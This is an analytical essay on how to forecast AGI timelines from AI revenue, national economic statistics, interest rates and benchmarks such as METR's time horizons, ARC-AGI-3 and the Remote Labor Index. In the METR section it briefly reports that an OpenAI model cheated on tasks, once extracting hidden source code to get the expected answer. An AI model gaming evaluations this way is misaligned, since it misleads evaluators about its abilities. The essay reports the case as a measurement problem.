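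A lasting boom would therefore probably move the slowdown from around 2030 into the early or middle 2030s and make it more gradual. Computing power would then keep growing quickly for a few more years, which is a reason to raise the probability that AGI arrives in those years. If the boom lasts and AGI still hasn't arrived by, say, 2036, lack of money will be a weak explanation.

Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so revenue earned in 2026 can do more to ease shortages of power and chips in 2031 than in 2027. Money can do less about some other limits, such as the supply of training data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words and will grow by only half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available, and models can generate some more.

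### Cheaper AI and better AI

People also cite the rapid fall in AI prices as a sign that AGI is coming. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024 Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost 12 cents, about 300 times less. These prices come from Epoch AI, which measured on six benchmarks how quickly the cost of matching an older model fell.

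*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's FutureTech group, measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared token prices within market tiers, such as economy models.

| Source | What became cheaper | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model that matches an older model's score | 9 to 900 times |
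| Epoch AI | The same, for GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Achieving a given score on a whole benchmark | 5 to 10 times |
| Du | A token from an economy model | 1.9 times |
| Du | A token from a mid-priced model | 1.6 times |

Du's figures are halving times of 1.10 and 1.55 years, converted here to yearly rates. These rates of decline are low partly because economy models are far better than they were three years ago, so buyers get more for each token as well as paying less. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines it measured were recent at the time and might not last.

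All these figures describe the cost of something AI could already do. A lower price lets a hospital or a bank use that ability more widely, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone build a more capable model. The price might fall because a developer cut its profit margin to compete, or because it trained a small, cheaper model to imitate a large one that already existed, a technique called distillation. Cheaper chips do help with training, but the growth in computing power already includes them, so a forecaster shouldn't count them again.

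To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, so changes in profit margins matter less. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they found an improvement of about 3 times a year. This part of the price decline bears most directly on future capability, though some of it may come from distillation.

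It also concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. The two costs overlap more than they used to, because companies now train reasoning models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing what worked. If each attempt costs less, the same budget pays for more training.

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of testing frontier models on these benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. So the price of last year's abilities can fall sharply while the best available AI gets no cheaper to use.

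### How fast do algorithms improve?

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to the example's 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. It also cites a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times.

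*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a central estimate of 6 times a year for algorithmic progress. It first uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when only computation increases, then attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. The result depends heavily on the first step, with Llama 2 implying 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 implying 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland gives a similar best guess of 6.3 times for all software progress, including improvements made after the main training run.

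The highest estimate is that the cost of training a model to match what another model has already achieved falls by a factor of about 60 each year. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A commenter on the paper thought this was too high, because test questions leak into training data and developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but agreed that a factor of 3 was too low. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can learn from the leader's outputs.

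The uncertainty affects how much revenue matters. If algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 2 years with strong investment and 3.1 years with weak investment. The gap between strong and weak investment shrinks from two years to about one, as long as algorithmic progress doesn't depend on having more computers.

### Customers and researchers need the same chips

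A company can't use the same chip to answer a customer and train a new model at the same time. In the earlier example, the company tripled its computing power and raised the share serving customers from 40% to 60%, so its computing power for research only doubled. If that share had risen to 80%, research would have had no more computing power than the year before, even though the company used six times as much to serve customers.

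A company that uses chips to serve customers instead of for research may still be right to do so, because the extra revenue helps it buy more chips later. But research benefits only after a delay, and only if the company can get those chips. While chips are scarce, demand from paying customers also raises the price of renting them for everyone else, including university researchers and small companies with new ideas. To judge how much the boom is speeding up research, we would need to know how much computing power each company keeps for research, which we can't tell from its revenue.

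## Would economy-wide statistics say more than company revenue?

An AI industry could grow to $3 trillion without changing the rest of the economy much, so its size doesn't show that AI is transformative, which by definition requires such a change. One way to look for transformative AI is therefore to set aside the AI companies and watch national statistics: total output, output per hour, the return on investment, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers.

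All of these should rise if machines can replace people. Today a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to run them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If AI could run the machines and build more of them, that limit would disappear. Output could grow as fast as the stock of machines, most income would go to whoever owned them, and investors could keep adding machines without driving down the return. A popular product doesn't have these effects, even if it earns a lot of revenue.

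### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus turned this reasoning into six tests. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth rise rapidly.

Much depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. If machines improve while the workforce stays the same size, then

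capital income ÷ labour income = starting ratio × (improvement in machines)^(1 − 1/elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so capital's share of income rises as machines improve. At 0.8, the exponent is −0.25 and the share falls, because people become the scarce input and can charge more for their work.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* quotes a simulation in which Nordhaus assumes a constant workforce, machines that improve 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. The table simplifies this by keeping the number of machines fixed and starting capital's share of income at one third. Output growth is then capital's share multiplied by 10%.

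| Elasticity | | Now | After 36 years | After 73 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Capital's share | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.25 | Output growth | 3.3% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | Capital's share | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.8 | Output growth | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

In the first case growth speeds up even though the machines improve at a constant rate, and in the second it fades. Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25 for software development is far below 1, but it describes tools that still need people at every stage.

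Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The evidence was against one on four of his six tests. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but slowly enough to put a singularity about a century away.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats part of the exercise every month with US data. The lab dropped three of the tests and added other indicators, such as energy use, for a total of 12.

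| Nordhaus's test | What it would show | Stanford Digital Economy Lab's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for labour | Cheap machines can make up for scarce workers | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | The economy gets more from the same inputs | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Firms are piling up machines | Dropped, because the ratio could also fall |
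| Computing's share of capital rises | The new machines are mostly computers and software | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Unmeasured productivity growth rises | Official accounts are missing the gains | Dropped for now for lack of regular data |

Of the 12 indicators, the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it saw no decisive evidence overall. The lab compares each series with the range it would expect if the pre-2020 trend had gone flat in 2010. A series can therefore be rated strong just by continuing to rise as it did before ChatGPT existed, as capital's share of income did.

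Estimates of US productivity growth in 2025 differ a good deal. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, put it at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the country is moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", in which its earlier efforts start to show up in the output figures. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. Even 2.7% is below what the United States averaged for eight years during the internet boom.

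Productivity can also rise without any new technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that output per hour rises when firms shed surplus staff after a downturn. Growth in capital also slowed, which would be odd if firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale.

GDP has a different problem. Building data centres adds to it whether or not the AI inside them turns out to be useful, so GDP growth driven by AI investment is partly another measure of the same boom. The Nightly cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related spending accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025.

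### Interest rates and the end of saving

Output and productivity statistics measure past activity, whereas interest rates depend on what people expect to happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter much less to them then. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save either. Both would rather spend now, so borrowers have to offer more interest to get their money. In the standard model,

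real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1%, the dislike of uneven spending is 1, and people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. With expected growth still at 2%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%.

Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

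The argument works best against near-certainty about transformative AI, because a lower probability has a much smaller effect on interest rates. Suppose a bond pays out in 30 years, and the payment will be worth almost nothing to its owner if transformative AI comes first, because the owner will be either dead or enormously rich. A 20% chance of that lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which adds only 0.7 percentage points to the annual interest rate over 30 years. The increase in the annual rate is −ln(1 − probability) ÷ years.

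| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays out | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits, since most people would still have some use for the money. If investors gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years, the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

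The Stanford lab described ten-year real rates in the United States as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. In July 2026 it counted them as mild evidence of a transformation, after rating them neutral in an earlier edition of its tracker. But government borrowing or an ordinary investment boom can also raise real rates. The hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres have to come from savers who could have lent to someone else.

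High share prices are much weaker evidence than high interest rates would be. At a 5% return, investors can justify Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation if they expect it to earn about $75 billion a year indefinitely, which is less than 0.1% of world output. They needn't expect anyone outside the company to get richer. A government bond has no direct connection to AI, so its price should fall only if investors expect AI to change incomes generally, or to end them. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) makes the same point about US Treasury bonds.

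Economists also dispute whether rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. But if AI produced a treatment that added 30 healthy years to people's lives, they might want to save for it, and rates could fall. People who fear a catastrophe may also keep their savings in case they survive and need the money, which would weaken the extinction half of the argument.

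Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason for interest rates to rise even more. In his model, households that own more wealth when transformative AI arrives control more of the AI workforce. People therefore want to hold capital even if it earns little in the meantime, and lenders demand high interest to make up for the control over AI workers they give up. One-year rates in the model rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Actual rates are far lower, so either few investors expect transformative AI soon or few think this way.

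### Growth of 3.5% after rapid AI progress

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would change growth much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of US growth, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming that progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

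The rapid scenario is extreme. By 2030, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers reminded respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or slow adoption might limit its use.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile after rapid progress |
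|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some added that GDP might be lower if large numbers of people stopped working. An extra percentage point of annual growth would still make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050.

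Schubert suspects that respondents didn't fully absorb the rapid scenario before forecasting its effects. He also thinks most of them have spent little time on how AI might affect growth, so they aren't experts on it the way climate scientists are on warming. It is hard to picture a country with robots that can do nearly any job growing more slowly than the United States did in the late 1990s. But respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the superforecasters, who habitually take hypothetical questions seriously, gave only a slightly higher figure.

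The scenario also stops in 2030, while the forecasts run for another two decades. Respondents had to make their own assumptions about what AI would do in those decades, and the blog Bayesian Investor suggests that these probably diverged widely.

The survey is poor support for long timelines in any case. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for rapid, and still forecast ordinary growth. Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they differed on how capable AI would affect it, and less because they differed on how soon such AI would arrive. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth may therefore still expect something close to AGI within a few years.

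If the economists are right, GDP would also be a very slow way to detect rapid AI progress. US growth varies by roughly 2 percentage points from one year to the next, so it would take about 16 years of data to distinguish average growth of 3.5% from 2.5% with reasonable confidence.

### Waiting for 10% growth

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that companies' own declarations of AGI were meaningless and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. At today's prices, that growth would add about $12 trillion to world output in a year, more than 100 times the combined August run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

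Nobody could train a model to pass this test without doing something enormously useful. It would also be hard to pass by accident. China grew at around 10% a year for long stretches by adopting technology from richer countries, but the world as a whole can't grow that way because it has no richer country to copy.

AGI could exist for years before it showed up in economy-wide statistics. AI as Normal Technology predicts that the least productive sectors will hold back long-run growth, and doubts that making scientific ideas easier to produce would help much, because producing new findings isn't what limits science. On that view, people will recognize AGI only in retrospect, from what it eventually did. Even if AI spread five times as fast as electricity did in American factories, several years could pass between the invention of AGI and the resulting growth.

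So ordinary growth today is only slight evidence against short timelines. In the earlier example, someone who has seen the boom gives "near" a 28% chance. Suppose today's unremarkable statistics had a 95% chance of appearing if AGI is a few years away, and a 99% chance otherwise. Seeing them would then lower the chance of "near" to 27%. The same statistics would be much stronger evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming the economy.

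Interest rates can move before growth does, because investors act on what they expect. But investors see the same revenue figures and test scores as everyone else, so a bond price is more like another forecast than a new measurement of AI.

The delay matters most if AI takes over AI research before it takes over other work. That could happen inside a few companies with several thousand employees each, and it could be well under way before national output changed measurably.

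## Does progress on longer and less familiar tasks say more about timelines?

Researchers can test a new model within weeks of getting access to it, long before it could affect national output. AGI forecasters most often cite METR's tests, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Other organisations test whether models can handle work unlike anything in their training.

### How METR measures a time horizon

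METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, METR counts it as a 4-hour task. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

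The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and see the results, and a program scores the attempts. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, so this is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

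Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and k is 1. Its chance of success is 94% on a one-hour task, 67% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 4 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives the same 80% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model would have at least a 99% chance only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

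A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

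### From two seconds to a working week

METR has changed its tasks and methods over the years, so the figures below aren't perfectly comparable.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
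| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives the figure for o3. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of that paper's co-authors, gives the figure for Opus 4.5. The figure for Astra is less certain because it comes secondhand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

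The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is also the latest figure Faisal reports. The estimates differ mainly because they start in different years.

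According to the forum post, the pace is likely to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Once that training takes up a sizable share of their computing power, they can't keep expanding it faster than they add computers.

The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond them, where METR has no data. A few results can then move the estimate by many hours.

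METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. But the lengths of these tasks are partly estimates, since timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) said its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes inflates the horizon, but counting them as failures may make it too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

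### How long until a working month?

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. The table extends the calculation to a working year and a whole career.

| Time horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
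| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

If we count from Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, models would be able to do month-long tasks by mid-2027 at the faster pace, or by the spring of 2028 at the slower one. Astra can reportedly do tasks that take a working week, which fits the faster pace.

Such a date is not a forecast for AGI, because nobody knows which of these horizons would amount to AGI, or whether any would. One reason to choose the first row is that most jobs involve little planning beyond a month, so an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. But METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, while an employee's month of work draws on years of knowledge about the company and its customers.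 Choosing the last row instead of the first moves the date by almost three years at the faster pace and more than five at the slower one. Larsen preferred to extrapolate revenue for this reason.

The doubling time could also change. If a model has the same small chance of ruining its work in every hour of a task, a 16-hour horizon means a 4.2% chance per hour, and a 167-hour horizon means 0.4%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. But a model that noticed and repaired its own mistakes could manage far longer tasks, so its horizon might jump. METR's original paper attributes much of the past improvement to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. It also reports that an ordinary exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up towards infinity.

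### Tidy tasks and thin baselines

Each of METR's tasks has clear instructions and a program to mark the result, which makes them more like exam questions than like most jobs. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, thinks this is one reason the results don't imply that AGI is close. METR scored its longer tasks for messiness out of 16. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

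METR agrees with much of this. It found that models did worse on the messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of using automatic scoring. For example, code can pass every test but still be too badly organised to use.

There are also few tasks at the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for models released in 2025. Solving one more of them raises a model's success rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

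Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the design isn't good enough for such an influential chart. The human times are one weak point. If the slowest of the three people in the earlier example had given up, METR would have recorded the task as 2.8 hours instead of 4. The testers' unfamiliarity with the project, on the other hand, lengthens the recorded times. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field well might be up to ten times faster.

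An error that affects every task equally would have a limited effect on the forecast. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The date for month-long tasks would come one doubling later, or about four months. Errors that grow with task length would matter more because they would distort the doubling time. Such errors are quite possible if METR relies more on estimates for its longest tasks.

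In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubt that the chart means very much. One problem is that the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A parody called *METR Time Horizon 2.0* applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel. On 23 tasks that suit a spreadsheet, Excel has a 50% time horizon of 54 working weeks, which would put it ahead of every AI model in METR's series even though it can't do a year of someone's job.

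METR's tasks are far more varied than arithmetic, but the parody's point about the choice of tasks is fair. The best reply is to test other sets of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR expects the horizons for all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

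Suppose the longest office tasks models can handle are only a hundredth as long as the longest software tasks they can handle, but both horizons double every four months. Office work would then be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years. In that case, a short horizon outside software would delay the forecast without refuting it. But the data for many areas outside software are less reliable than METR's main results, and if horizons there doubled more slowly, the gap would widen every year.

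*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a much larger set of more than 6,000 work tasks, drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers gave the results over 60,000 ratings. The study found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. It included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it supports a wide trend in written work but not in all work.

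A reader who replied to Witkin at Transformer thought the chart plainly contains some information, and asked critics to predict exactly where the trend would fail to carry over. METR's November update begins to test this with tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover two tasks at one point in time, so they show a weakness but not how fast it is shrinking.

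### What happens on real research tasks

Naam compares METR's chart with records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use AI. He finds that models complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's trend and the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argues that OpenAI's real horizon is growing much more slowly than the trend.

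The second claim depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that its agents attempted without help. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by drawing the type of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two figures for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
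| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the implied 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie well below two hours, the shortest task length used in the calculation. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents became able to do many more hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones.

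So Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real work AI can do reliably, but his evidence for slow growth is weaker. An employer who has to check every result will care more about the 80% horizon, but a forecaster who wants to know what AI can sometimes do should also watch the 50% horizon.

### Do language models lack something general?

A model might successfully write software for a month because it was trained on millions of programs, and still do badly at a job for which there is little training data. Some researchers think that language models, however useful they become, will lack an ability that general intelligence requires.

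Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that predicting text teaches a system too little about how the world works, and that AI needs an internal model of the world to plan with. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the missing ability was learning on the job. Both claims are compatible with high AI revenue.

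Both claims do suggest that models should struggle in unfamiliar situations. The nonprofit ARC Prize tries to test this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. People can solve all of the games.

| Model | Date | Score in the standard setup |
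|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (Claude Opus 4.6) | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% in a different setup, and many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The harness used for Astra's 99.9% also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

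The standard harness is a bit like making someone play chess while forgetting everything after each move except what they wrote on a notepad. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of preserving Sol's reasoning and compressing its older context. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. With its reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the harness that preserves more of its state, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

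Astra's 62.7% is the fair score to compare with earlier models, and it already shows very rapid progress. The 99.9% is better evidence of what the complete system can do, because a company that uses Astra can also preserve its reasoning.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't handle new situations. Newman wrote in 2025 that Claude 3.7 could solve almost none of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, though people often solved its puzzles in minutes. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder for AI, but AI beat it after about six months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did.

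The game results don't refute the narrower claim about learning on the job. The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, and ARC Prize says that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Patel's biologist learns over months, from colleagues and from experiments that sometimes mislead her, and she still has the skill the following year. A model can master a game in one session without being able to learn this way or retain the skill. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once they knew what the test looked like, so some of the gain may come from familiarity.

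### A test made of paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses work that someone paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated videos, data analysis and web apps. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work across 23 fields, an average of about 25 hours each.

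An AI agent gets the same assignment as a paid professional and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the two results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in late 2025, or six of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the later scores. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. In the results published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, or about 39 projects.

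The index has therefore risen more than sixfold in less than a year, but even Fable 5 failed on five out of six projects. On METR's software tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 39% of 25-hour tasks, assuming the curve used earlier. Fable 5 came out after Mythos Preview, so its low RLI score suggests that success on software carries over only partly to drawing, video and design. The comparison is loose because RLI projects vary a lot in length and a client's standard is stricter than an automatic test's.

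The scoring also misses some progress. An agent gets no credit for a video that is nearly good enough, so its success rate may stay low for a long time and then climb quickly as many projects become good enough at around the same time. The index is therefore a fair guide to which jobs a client could hand over today, but a poor guide to how close agents are to doing the rest.

Even a perfect score on the RLI wouldn't show that AI had reached AGI. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tests like it use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. A freelance designer, for example, has to find clients and talk them out of bad ideas, but RLI tasks start with a brief that someone has already written.

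In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The institute is small and its work is unusual, but its staff know what a good result looks like, and automatic scoring tends to miss that.

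### Why test scores are better evidence than revenue

A model's test score doesn't depend on how many customers its maker has, what it charges or how many chips it can rent. If OpenAI doubled its sales next month without changing Astra, Astra's time horizon would stay the same. If progress halted, tests would also show it much sooner than revenue would, because new models' time horizons would stop getting longer.

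Richard Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while their opponents cite measures such as METR's. Market indicators have the advantage that customers try models on messy work that no researcher has turned into a test, and many stop paying if the results are poor. But customers can't try unreleased models, and their spending doesn't show which abilities are still missing.

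Test scores are also biased. Tasks that a program can mark are the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so developers can make the most progress on the work that researchers find easiest to measure. Even an unbiased score has no natural scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size the way a thermometer does. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks and going from 16-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks are both one doubling, but nobody can show that they are equal improvements in ability.

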